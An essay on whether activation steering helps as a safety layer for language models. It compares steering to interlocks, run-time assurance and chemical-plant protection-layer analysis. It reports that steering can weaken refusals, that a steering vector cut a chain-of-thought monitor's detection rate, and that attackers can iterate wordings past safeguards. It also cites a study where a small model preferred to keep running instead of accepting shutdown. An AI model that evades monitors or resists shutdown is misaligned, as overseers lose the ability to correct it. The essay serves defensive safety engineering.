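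Steering for honesty, corrigibility or another safety goal is closer to the studies of unrelated traits. Li and Kasneci tested corrigibility as one of three traits, and steering Llama 8B towards it raised attack success by 18 points on average. An operator who steers a model to accept correction could therefore also make it more likely to help with harmful requests.

Siu and colleagues found a similar problem when they steered Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer errors about the text it was given. The steered model complied with more harmful requests, agreed more often with toxic statements about demographic groups and did worse on moral questions. This happened even when they applied the steering only to prompts that resembled the target cases. In general, though, successful steering against factual errors had few side effects.

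Reversing a harmful steering vector doesn't reliably make a model safer. In the study of nine traits, changing the sign of the multiplier roughly reversed the effect on attacks, which suggests that steering away from sycophancy would help protect a model. But Li and Kasneci found that steering Llama 8B in either direction could make it more vulnerable. The success rate of one automated attack rose by 30 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 24 points at −1.5.

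Whether to remove the refusal component from a steering vector also depends on what the vector is for. Removing it from a refusal vector would eliminate most of the vector's usefulness. For an honesty vector, removal makes sense if the vector points against refusal, but would lose some protection if the vector points towards it.

All these studies measured damage to the model's own refusals. Steering can also disturb the readings of a probe on the same model, which matters when an operator relies on the probe to detect failures. Steering does not affect a guard model that reads only the user's prompt.

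### How much damage would cancel the benefit?

Steering reduces harm overall only if it prevents more harmful outputs than it causes. Let u be the share of outputs that would be harmful without steering, e the efficacy, and g the share of safe outputs that steering turns harmful. The share of harmful outputs with steering is then

u(1 − e) + (1 − u)g

The first term is the harm that steering fails to prevent, and the second is the harm it adds. Steering breaks even when the total equals u, which gives

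g = eu / (1 − u)

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 outputs (2%) would be harmful without steering, and that steering prevents half of them. If steering also makes 100 of the 9,800 safe outputs (1.02%) harmful, there will still be 200 harmful outputs.

| Harmful outputs without steering | Safe outputs that steering can spoil before the benefit is gone, at 50% efficacy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 1.02% |
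| 20% | 12.5% |
| 83% | All of them, with some benefit left |

The last row matches the jailbreak test of activation capping on the Qwen model, where 83% of responses were harmful without capping. At 50% efficacy, steering could make every safe response in such a test harmful and still reduce the total number of harmful responses. A test of strong jailbreaks therefore can't show whether steering does net harm in ordinary use, where harmful outputs are rare and the break-even rate is low.

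An average over all safe outputs can also be misleading, because most of them, such as soup recipes, are unlikely to become harmful when steered. The outputs most at risk are refusals of harmful requests. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 requests are harmful, and that without steering the model answers 200 of them and refuses 300. If only refusals are at risk, steering breaks even when it turns 100 of the 300, or a third, into harmful answers. The compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B turned at least 37% of refusals into harmful answers, which is worse than breaking even. A refusal vector should turn far fewer, but the corrigibility result shows why a developer would need to measure the rate for other safety vectors.

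An output filter lowers the break-even rate further if steering mostly prevents harm that the filter would have caught. In the earlier example with hard demands, 140 new harmful answers were enough to cancel the gain from steering on 1,000 demands. At the same ratio, 28 would be enough for the 200 harmful outputs here. That is 0.29% of the safe outputs, compared with 1.02% when steering is used alone.

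The formula counts every harmful output equally. If steering prevents 100 insults but causes one set of usable instructions for making a nerve agent, it has made the system more dangerous, even though the total has fallen by 99. A developer can avoid this mistake by calculating the total separately for each kind of harm.

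## Can a failed intervention be detected and turned into a stop?

A failed intervention does no harm if another part of the system detects the bad answer and withholds it. Industrial machines have long used interlocks, which prevent an action unless a sensor has confirmed a required condition. Microwave ovens have them too, and won't heat while the door is open. An interlock limits the damage when the rest of the machine fails, but doesn't make the rest more reliable.

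### The parts of an interlock

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, and a turntable had to move a target and a flattener into the beam's path. According to *Turntable Positioning*, a technical note on the machine, firing without the flattener gives a dangerously high dose. Manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. Such an interlock has four parts, each with a counterpart in a language model.

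| Part | Radiation machine | Steered model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Switches that report the turntable's position | A guard model or probe that reads the steered answer |
| Decision rule | Allow the beam only if the position matches the chosen treatment | Release the answer only if its harm score is low enough |
| Actuator | A circuit that cuts power to the beam | Code that withholds the answer or blocks an agent's action |
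| Safe state | Beam off | A refusal, or a handover to a person |

Steering corresponds to the motor that turns the turntable. The motor is meant to produce the right condition, and the interlock checks whether it did. With steering, a probe first detects a risky request, then the system steers the model and checks the result. If the result fails the check, the system refuses the request or hands it over to a person.

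An interlock needs positive confirmation before it lets the beam turn on, so a failed switch leaves the beam off. An output filter can instead release every answer in which it detects no harm. If that filter times out, the answer may go out unchecked.

### Four ways to apply steering

A system that steers constantly adds the same vector, m·v, to every token. A triggered system adds it only when the model's activations show signs of risk. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes two examples: CAST, which looks for a pattern in the activations before applying refusal steering, and SafeSwitch, which uses a probe. An adaptive system rescales the vector at each token:

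h ← h + g·m·v

Here g is a probe's estimate of risk, between 0 and 1. If m·v is (2, 0), the activation of a token with g = 0.9 moves by 1.8, while that of a token in a soup recipe with g = 0.05 moves by 0.1. A fourth design adds a check after any of the other three.

| Design | When the system steers | What the operator learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Always | Nothing about this request |
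| Triggered | When a probe's score passes a threshold | Whether the request looked risky |
| Adaptive | In proportion to a probe's score at each token | How risky each token looked |
| Steering and a check | As in any of the above | Whether the resulting answer looked harmful |

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three designs on prompts written to provoke toxic text. Its adaptive method uses a small classifier at each layer, trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The table gives the toxicity that remained at the strongest steering possible without much loss of fluency or general knowledge.

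| Model | No steering | Constant, mean-difference vector | Triggered (CAST) | Adaptive, mean-difference vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |

The adaptive version did best on all three models, probably because it could steer toxic text strongly without degrading other text. Triggered steering did much worse than constant steering on Gemma, perhaps because the trigger missed many toxic prompts. Herbster and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that steering every token equally damaged general abilities more than selective steering did, and made the model repeat itself in long conversations.

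Adaptive steering is therefore a better way to steer. But a third of the original toxicity remained on the largest model, and none of the first three designs would detect it.

### A trigger does not confirm success

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) shows how large the gap between detection and success can be. In the study, a very small model had to choose between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. When a classifier recognised a shutdown scenario and the model preferred to keep running, the system tried up to five steering strengths, weakest first, and accepted the first one that changed the answer.

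On new scenarios, the classifier recognised 72 of the 96 that involved a shutdown. Each scenario appeared twice, once with the options in each order. The model preferred to keep running in 84 of the recognised cases, and steering changed its answer in 2 of them. An operator who logged only whether the classifier triggered would have seen a 75% detection rate but not the 82 cases where steering failed.

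Davaripour's system checked its results, but when no steering strength worked, it returned the original answer that steering was meant to change. An interlock would have imposed the shutdown instead. The model accepted shutdown in 76 of 192 cases without steering and 78 with it. If the system had imposed a shutdown in all 82 failed cases, the total would have been 160. It might also have interrupted 16 of the 192 unrelated cases, because the classifier wrongly flagged some of those. Almost all the extra safety would have come from the classifier and from shutting down by default, because steering reduced the number of shutdowns the system would have had to force by only two.

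A trigger can also be based on likely mistakes instead of risky topics. The method in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) steers only when a classifier predicts that the model will get a problem wrong, because steering on every problem made some correct answers wrong. The prediction is about the unsteered model, so it doesn't show that the steered answer is right.

Reading the same direction again after steering doesn't help much either. One of Herbster and colleagues' methods reflects a token's activation across the boundary between honest and dishonest text. With the boundary at 3, a token at position 1 moves to 5, and one at 2.9 moves to 3.1. The reflection guarantees that a probe reading the same direction at that layer will score both as honest, whatever the model writes next. In *CounterSteer*, one direction detected attacks but barely changed behaviour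 when used for steering. Steering along it could pass this test and still leave the attacks as successful as before.

The check has to look at what the model does after steering is applied. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to do this early in the answer. They collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small models and had another model label each one as steered too little, steered successfully or steered so hard that it no longer made sense. They then trained a classifier to compare the activations with and without steering over the first few tokens.

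The classifier correctly labelled 87% to 93% of the over-steered answers and 68% to 77% of the under-steered ones, but it also mislabelled 20% to 37% of the successful answers as under-steered. If an operator used it to block failures among 1,000 answers, half under-steered and half successful, it would miss roughly 115 to 160 failures and block at least 100 to 185 good answers. These rates may not hold for harmful requests, because the steering targeted traits such as using emojis or adopting a persona. A check made early in an answer also can't catch one that opens with a refusal and then supplies the instructions.

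*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* proposes a complete version of the design, in which a second probe reads the start of the answer and halts it. However, its author has since reported that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported.

### How much does the check have to catch?

Suppose that an output check, used alone, misses 10% of demands. Out of 1,000 demands, it stops 900 and lets 100 through. The developer then adds steering, which fails on half of them. The share of failed interventions that the check catches is its detection coverage, c. If steering fails on a share f of demands, the share that gets past both is

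f(1 − c)

With f at 50% and c at 90%, this is 5%.

| Arrangement | Steering prevents the harm | Check stops the answer | Harm gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check alone | – | 900 | 100 |
| Steering, 90% coverage | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Steering, 80% coverage | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Steering, 60% coverage | 500 | 300 | 200 |

At 90%, steering halves the harm. At 80%, it adds no safety, because 100 harmful answers get through, as many as the check alone would have missed. This happens, for example, when steering fails in every case the check would miss and doesn't change the check's verdicts.

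At 60%, the stack is worse than the check alone, and overlap can't explain that. The check alone misses 100 demands, so at most those 100 could get through if steering left its failures as easy to catch as before. When 200 get through, at least 100 must be answers that the check would have stopped without steering. Steering has changed these answers enough that the check misses them, but they are still harmful.

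More effective steering can tolerate lower coverage. The break-even point is

c = 1 − (miss rate of the check alone) / f

which is 80% in this example. If steering failed on only 20% of demands, coverage could fall to 50% before the stack did worse than the check alone.

A developer has to measure the check's detection coverage on steered answers that are still harmful. Once steering is on, the only harmful answers left to catch are the ones it failed to prevent. These may come from harder requests and may be worded differently, so the check's ordinary catch rate, 90% here, may not hold for them.

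### Fewer blocked answers

Adding steering with 80% coverage to the check doesn't change the amount of harm, but it cuts the number of blocked answers from 900 to 400. The main benefit is then usefulness, since the system gives an acceptable answer where it would otherwise have given none.

The size of that benefit depends on what steering produces. When refusal steering works, the user gets a refusal, which may be politer than a blocked response but is hardly more useful. Successful honesty steering gives the user a truthful account of the mistake in the code review, which is much better than an error message. ALTSTEER aims for a similar benefit with harmful requests by steering towards a constructive alternative instead of a flat refusal.

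This benefit can be a good reason to use steering. It may also improve safety indirectly if users would otherwise move to a less protected product, but the 1,000 demands give no evidence of that.

### When steering hides a failure

There is some evidence that steering can make a check less reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model chose software libraries for coding tasks under constraints that could influence its choice, while a second model monitored its written reasoning. When a constraint changed the choice, the monitor found that constraint in the reasoning 90% of the time without steering, but only 63% with a steering vector meant to make the model rationalise. Adding a system prompt raised the figure to at least 92%.

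The test had only 44 runs in each condition, and the paper treats it as an early exploration. The researchers also chose a vector that was likely to hide the influence. A refusal vector would do so only by accident, for instance by adding apologies and warnings to an answer that still contained the instructions. However, Fan and colleagues' classifier was best at recognising over-steered answers, so a steering failure that garbles the text may be easier to catch than an ordinary harmful answer.

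The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how badly a hidden failure can end. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes one case in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and changed it to electrons so quickly that a software fault left the machine with mismatched settings. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and reported a malfunction, but its display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the accident.

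The display was wrong because the beam had saturated the chambers that measured the dose, which made them give a low reading. A steering failure might similarly disable the filter meant to detect it, by producing text that the filter can't classify correctly.

The same fault existed in the software of an older machine, the Therac-20, but it was only a nuisance there because independent protective circuits kept the beam off. The main symptom was blown fuses whenever new students practised on the machine at the University of Chicago. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer had replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software checks, so the computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

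The manufacturer eventually added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. It also added interlocks, independent of the computer, for beam scanning and energy selection. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, it added these interlocks because the code for both functions was too complex for inspectors to be confident that it had no errors, even though they had found none.

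A steered model that reviews its own answer resembles the Therac-25's computer, because the same altered activations shape both the answer and the review. A separate guard model that reads only the finished text is closer to the Therac-20's circuits. The guard model can still make mistakes, as the earlier results on shared difficulty suggest, but steering can affect it only through the text.

### Run-time assurance

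Control engineers have developed the same idea for systems too complex to verify. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted component takes over when a complex one approaches the limits of safe operation. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers have since applied the approach to flight control and spacecraft.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual parts: a learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism that switches between them. A learned controller might fly an aircraft along the most efficient path while the monitor tracks its speed and angle. If the aircraft nears the limits of safe flight, the switch hands control to a simple autopilot. Engineers have to prove only that the other parts take over in time, not that the learned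 controller is safe.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this argument holds. The complex component must have no way to act except through the gate that approves its actions. The fallback must be safe whenever the gate hands over to it. The set of actions the gate accepts must be fixed in advance, with a low probability that it contains an unsafe one. Wan and colleagues prove that the limit on the risk then holds whatever the complex component does, even if someone replaces it with a malicious one.

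In such a system, steering is part of the complex component. It can change how often the fallback takes over, so the gain is again in usefulness, as in the row with 80% coverage. Steering may also reduce the actual risk below the guaranteed limit, but the limit is the same whether or not steering works.

The third condition rules out a tempting shortcut, which is to keep steering until an answer passes. If a check wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one in k attempts is

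1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a check wrongly passes 5% of failed interventions and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one failure is 23% over five failed attempts, 40% over ten and 92% over fifty. If the check makes the same judgement every time, retrying doesn't raise the risk. But an operator who tries five steering strengths and releases the first answer that passes gives the check up to five chances to be wrong. It would be safer to allow one attempt and then stop, or to measure the check's error rate over the whole procedure, including retries.

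These conditions are harder to meet with a language model than with an aircraft. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), systems built on such models typically have no certified operating region and no verified fallback with set conditions for switching to it. Engineers can specify the speed at which a wing stalls, but they have no comparable threshold for when advice becomes dangerous. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting these methods to language-model agents as an open question.

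Developers can at least prevent a system from bypassing its safety check. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a gate between an AI agent and the cloud systems it manages, so that no change goes ahead without approval. The gate enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is safe remains probabilistic. The same would be true of a steered model with a guard model checking its answers. Ordinary code can ensure that a failed check blocks the answer, but the guard model may still pass an answer it should fail.

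### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

A chatbot's safe state is usually a refusal, but this depends on the conversation. Someone who describes taking an overdose needs a phone number for emergency help, and a refusal without one could make things worse.

An agent may already have changed something by the time a check fails. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a safe halt for an agent that manages the electric power systems of a vehicle fleet. When data are missing or evidence conflicts, the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person. This works if doing nothing is safe until the person responds.

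Suppose instead that an agent is moving a customer database to a new server. It is supposed to copy the records, verify the copy, redirect the website and then delete the original. Stopping it after the copy is harmless, because the website still uses the original. Stopping it halfway through redirecting the website could leave some orders on each server. If it has already deleted the original without verifying the copy, stopping it won't restore any records missing from the copy.

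Wan and colleagues' rule for acceptable actions addresses this problem. The gate should allow an action only if the fallback will still be possible afterwards. In the database example, it would block the deletion until the agent had verified the copy, and block the redirection until there was a way to undo it. Emails and payments are harder to undo, so the check has to finish before the agent sends them.

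Where the check belongs depends on how soon the output takes effect. A probe might detect a steering failure 200 tokens after it happened, which is soon enough for a chatbot if the system holds the answer back until it is complete, but too late for an agent that issued a command after 50 tokens. Steering may be more useful for an agent than for a chatbot, since each success avoids an interruption that could leave a task half finished.

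### What false stops cost

A false alarm from the check blocks a good answer, whereas a false trigger only causes unnecessary steering. When Davaripour's classifier wrongly flagged 8 unrelated scenarios, for example, the model's final answers to them stayed the same. Developers can therefore make the trigger sensitive, but they need to be more careful with the check, particularly as false refusals build up when several safeguards run together.

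Some false stops are unavoidable. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that look similar to the gate but require different decisions:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate allows something unsafe, β is the chance that it stops something it should have allowed, and δ measures how different the situations look, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinguishable. Suppose a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner send nearly the same question, so that δ is 0.2. If the gate may allow at most 5% of the dangerous requests, it must stop at least 75% of the legitimate ones. Better steering can't change this, so the gate needs more information, such as who is asking.

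Steering also raises the share of the check's stops that are false. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests are demands, and that the check wrongly stops 1% of the other 9,800, or 98. Without steering, a check with 90% coverage also stops 180 of the demands, so 35% of its stops are false. If steering works on half of the demands, the check stops only 90 of the remaining 100, and the share of false stops rises to 52%. A reviewer would then find that most blocked answers are harmless, even though the system has become safer.

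People who see many false stops learn to override them. The operator in Tyler was used to the machine pausing often for no serious reason, so when it stopped after the overdose, she pressed "P" to proceed, as usual. The machine fired again. *The Operator Interface*, another note on the Therac-25, says that an operator could resume treatment this way up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

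Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, repeated a design principle that the "P" key had violated: it should be easy to reach a safe state and hard to reach an unsafe one. Applying this to a steered model would let a reviewer keep an answer blocked with one click but require them to read it and record a reason before releasing it. Each false stop would then take more of the reviewers' time, so the developer has to plan for that time when using the interlock.

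## What must be shown before a safeguard is counted?

Adding steering or an output check to a stack of safeguards lowers the assessed risk only if an assessor gives it credit. Chemical engineers usually decide which safeguards get credit by using layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which several companies developed in the 1990s. Under its strict rules, a safeguard can prevent accidents for years and still get no credit.

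### How layer of protection analysis works

The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and estimates how often something will start it, then multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand. If the result is above the target, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

The Purdue University slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, analyze a distillation column that could burst under pressure. A control loop fails about once in ten years and lets the pressure rise. The relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred, so an explosion occurs about once in 1,000 years. The target is once in 100,000 years, so the plant needs a further hundredfold reduction. The example also lists an interlock in the ordinary control system and an operator's response, but counts neither. An interlock that used equipment from the failed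 loop couldn't be counted, because the fault that starts the accident would disable the interlock too.

A developer could make the same calculation for a chat model. Suppose users' requests lead the model to produce 1,000 harmful answers a month, and an output filter misses 5% of them. Users would then receive 50 harmful answers a month. If the target is 5, the developer needs a further tenfold reduction.

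The starting figure has to come from the model without steering. If the developer counts harmful answers from a steered model, the count already reflects any benefit from steering, and crediting steering as well would count that benefit twice. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes a similar mistake in chemical plants. Some companies' severity categories already allow for the chance that a leak doesn't catch fire, and some analysts then multiply by that chance again. Bridges and Dowell helped originate LOPA, and much of the paper lists ways people misuse it.

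The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* counts a safeguard as a protection layer only if it can stop a given scenario regardless of what started it and what the other layers do. The same device may qualify for one scenario and not for another, according to Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*. A vector that steers towards honesty might therefore count as a layer against deception but not against weapons instructions.

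At a minimum, Primatech requires a protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

### Is steering effective enough?

A safeguard is effective if it prevents the harm when it works as designed. Engineers also require a minimum reduction in risk. In the Purdue slides, each layer must reduce the risk at least tenfold, so its probability of failure on demand must be 10% or less. The first three rows of the table come from the slides, and the last comes from Lu and colleagues' test.

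| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 10% | 10-fold |
| Ordinary control loop | 10% | 10-fold |
| Relief valve in clean service | 1% | 100-fold |
| Activation capping against strong jailbreaks | About 50% | 2-fold |

BSI's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003), the British edition of an international standard, required an independent protection layer to reduce risk a hundredfold, not tenfold. In its worked example, the analysts still multiply by the tenfold reductions from a control loop and an alarm, but they call only the relief valve an "independent protection layer". The two sources therefore differ mostly in what they call an independent protection layer, and the smallest reduction that any single layer contributes in either is tenfold. A 2016 edition from the IEC, the international standards body, has replaced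 the 2003 one.

The threshold suits the precision of the method, which Bridges and colleagues describe as an order-of-magnitude estimate. In BSI's example, the plant had lost its cooling water once in 15 years, and the team rounded this to once in ten years. Such rounding can change the risk estimate almost as much as adding a safeguard that halves the risk.

Activation capping prevents about half of harmful responses, well short of the 90% needed for a tenfold reduction. To reach 90%, it would have to cut its failures to a fifth of their current rate. When it is combined with other safeguards, the 90% applies to the requests that the others miss.

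The results in *CounterSteer* come closer. Stopping 58% to 86% of the filter's misses reduces them sevenfold at best, but steering would have stopped all 21 misses in cases where the user had not told the agent to follow the retrieved material. Credit is specific to a scenario, so an assessor could consider crediting steering for that scenario alone if a larger test confirmed the result.

The claimed failure rate must also cover everything the safeguard needs to work. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a relief valve with shut-off valves in the same pipe. Studies at several companies found that the relief valve failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but that someone had left a shut-off valve closed 1% to 4% of the time. The committee behind the industry's guidebook therefore set the failure rate for the whole arrangement at 10%, until a site proves that it does better or installs something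 more reliable.

With steering, the equivalent of a closed valve is a server that runs the model without the steering vector, or with a vector made for an older version of the model. Suppose steering fails on 5% of demands when the server applies it, and a software fault leaves it off for 6% of requests. It then fails on 10.7% of demands, slightly above the 10% limit for a tenfold credit.

### Is steering independent?

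A protection layer's effectiveness can't depend on the event that started the accident, on a component of another credited layer, or on the conditions that made another layer fail. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (2020), Chambers, a scientist at Britain's safety regulator, describes a fuel tank whose level gauge also drives the high-level alarm. If the gauge sticks, the operators don't see the tank overfilling and the alarm doesn't sound. The alarm could still help if a ship pumped more fuel than expected, but Chambers credits it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk because the gauge doesn't meet the relevant standard.

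Steering resembles that alarm because it works through the same model whose behaviour it has to correct. Whether it is independent depends on what made the model misbehave. If the model doesn't recognise a disguised request as harmful, steering that has to be triggered may also stay off. A vector added to every prompt avoids this particular problem because it doesn't need a trigger.

The rule about conditions is the hardest for steering to meet. For example, a clever disguise that defeats the output filter may also defeat steering, even if the two share no components. Novice teams sometimes miss shared causes and so accept risks that are too high, according to Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination*.

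When two safeguards depend on each other, Primatech allows credit for only one. The cautious choice is to credit the one with the higher failure rate, and the alternative is to credit the one that acts first. Neither rule suits steering and an output filter. If steering fails on 50% of demands and the filter on 5%, steering has the higher failure rate and also acts first. Under either rule, the assessor would credit only steering and record a failure rate of 50%, so adding steering to the filter would appear to make the system ten times as dangerous. Crediting only the filter is cautious enough, provided that steering doesn't weaken the filter or cause new harm, because the two together would then fail on at most 5% of demands.

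### Can a developer audit steering?

Steering does best on auditability, which requires regular checks that a safeguard works and fails no more often than claimed. A developer can run the same prompt with and without the steering vector, and log which version of the vector each request received. In chemical plants, such checks are harder when the safeguard is a person. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how operators respond to critical alarms.

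Good records also depend on what people count as a failure. Bridges and colleagues note that site staff may leave out faults that somebody found and corrected before they caused a problem. A developer would make the same mistake by ignoring a steering failure because the output filter blocked the harmful answer before it reached the user.

Such near misses are valuable evidence. Bridges and colleagues think a plant should report 20 to 100 of them for every loss, but estimate that the industry reports about two. A stack could log them automatically, since each harmful answer that the filter blocks is a near miss for steering. The log would omit the harmful answers that the filter missed.

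A site's own results also override published figures. If workers find a relief valve damaged at every inspection, the textbook failure rate doesn't apply to that valve. By the same reasoning, a developer can't count steering as a safeguard based on a paper about another model.

AIChE's requirements include access security and control over changes. Both matter for steering because anyone who can edit the multiplier can switch the safeguard off or reverse it.

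### The case for partial credit

Giving no credit to a safeguard that halves the harm may seem too pessimistic. Jin and Summers (2016), in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, point out that many processes have layers that partly depend on each other. Ignoring the partial benefit of these layers is pessimistic, although treating them as independent may be too optimistic. In the experience of Bridges and colleagues, companies tend to overestimate risk and so spend money on safety systems they don't need.

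Jin and Summers combine two kinds of diagram to calculate the benefit of partly dependent layers. An event tree follows an accident forwards and branches wherever a layer can work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from a layer's failure to the components that could have caused it. Solving the two together accounts for a shared component whose failure disables two layers.

Suppose a probe screens 1,000 demands and misses 40. For each of the other 960, it switches on steering and also sends the answer to a guard model. Steering fails on half of these 960. The guard model would miss 96 of them, and steering fails on half of those 96 too.

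| Method | Harmful answers expected from 1,000 demands |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply the overall failure rates of steering and the guard model | 71 |
| Allow for the shared probe | 88 |
| Give steering no credit | 136 |

The first method is too optimistic because it counts the probe's misses as two independent failures. The last is too pessimistic because it leaves out the 48 harmful answers that steering prevents. Bridges and colleagues would not object to the middle figure. They say LOPA doesn't apply when layers aren't independent, and that analysts should use event trees or fault trees instead.

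The middle figure depends on the assumption that steering fails on half of the guard model's misses. If it fails on 90% of them, about 126 harmful answers get through, which is hardly better than the result without steering. A fault tree can show that two safeguards share a probe, but not how often the same disguise defeats both. Measuring that requires testing the safeguards together, and there appear to be no published tests of this kind for steering.

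Developers could collect the data themselves. If a filter misses 5% of demands, they would need to test about 2,000 demands to get 100 misses. If steering fails on 50 of those 100, they can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 59% of such demands, and could defend a claim that it removes at least 41% of the harm that gets past the filter.

A rigid minimum still has some merit. Bridges and colleagues describe analysts who find that a risk exceeds the target and then "cook" the numbers by inserting extra factors. Partial credit would make this easier. Ten weak safeguards that each supposedly remove a third of the remaining harm would reduce it 58-fold in the calculation. An assessor should therefore accept partial credit only if the developer measured it with the rest of the stack running.

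### How many demands are enough?

Suppose that a safeguard fails on a share p of demands. The chance that it handles n randomly chosen demands without a single failure is

(1 − p)^n

A safeguard that fails on 10% of demands has a 4.7% chance of getting through 29 demands without a failure, and a higher failure rate makes this less likely. Statisticians therefore say that passing this test gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. To support a rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 demands without a failure. A longer test can support the same claim even with a failure or two.

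| Failures in the test | Demands needed to support a rate below 10% | Demands needed to support a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

A safeguard that fails half the time has about one chance in 537 million of passing the 29-demand test. In *CounterSteer*, steering would have stopped 21 injections that the filter missed. That result supports only a failure rate below about 13%, which isn't yet enough for a tenfold credit.

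The developer has to choose the number of demands and the permitted failures before starting. Otherwise, the developer can easily keep trying until something passes. If 20 vectors each fail on 10% of demands and the developer tests each on 29 fresh demands, the chance that at least one vector passes is about 62%.

Each test input also has to be a real demand, and 29 rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 29 different requests. To claim a tenfold reduction on top of a filter, the developer needs 29 demands that the filter misses. If the filter misses 5% of demands, the developer has to run about 580 through it to find 29 misses, and about 5,980 to find 299.

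The calculation also assumes that the test demands come from the same distribution as the demands in real use. Google DeepMind researchers showed in early 2026 that a standard type of probe for detecting misuse, trained on short inputs, missed 99% of attacks in long ones. Passing 299 tests with short inputs would not have revealed this failure.

### Why attackers break the calculation

Unlike the pressure in a distillation column, an attacker can search for a safeguard's weaknesses by trying one wording after another and keeping the one that works. The demands on the safeguard in use then no longer resemble a random sample.

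Suppose steering fails on 1% of the possible wordings of a request. An attacker who tries 299 random wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer could test 299 random wordings without a failure, correctly conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and still have a safeguard that an attacker can defeat with a few hundred attempts.

The failure rate can then rise even though the safeguard hasn't changed. If the attacker publishes a wording that works and others copy it, steering will fail on nearly all of their requests.

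Developers can hire people to attack the system, but this measures how much effort a successful attack takes, not how often the safeguard will fail when it is needed. Anthropic's testers, for example, spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one set of safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many harmful requests). They found about one serious vulnerability per 200,000 queries. That figure depends on the testers' skill and on how long they tried, so an assessor can't use it as a probability of failure on demand.

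### What AI developers rely on now

The safeguards that Anthropic's testers attacked use a probe to screen all traffic and send about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone, because the two made partly different errors. In production, the system refused 0.05% of requests. Google DeepMind adopted a similar design, in which a probe passes about 8% of cases to a larger language model. The pair makes fewer errors than the language model alone.

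OpenAI also uses several safeguards together. In December 2025, it described its strategy for cybersecurity risks as a "layered safety stack", according to a Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, has published a report on how its members safeguard their most capable models. Common safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, screening prompts and answers with classifiers, reading activations with probes, and restricting who can use a model. Members test safeguards separately and together, partly because safeguards that work well alone can create new weaknesses when combined.

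The report does not describe activation steering as current practice. The nearest entry is "mechanistic interpretability-guided interventions", changes to a model based on an understanding of its internal workings, which the report lists as a research direction. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that interpretability techniques had seen little use in production. Some companies may use steering without disclosing it, but no developer appears to have said publicly that it relies on steering to keep a deployed model safe.

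Developers' rules focus on the risk that remains after all the safeguards have acted. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In November, it introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*).

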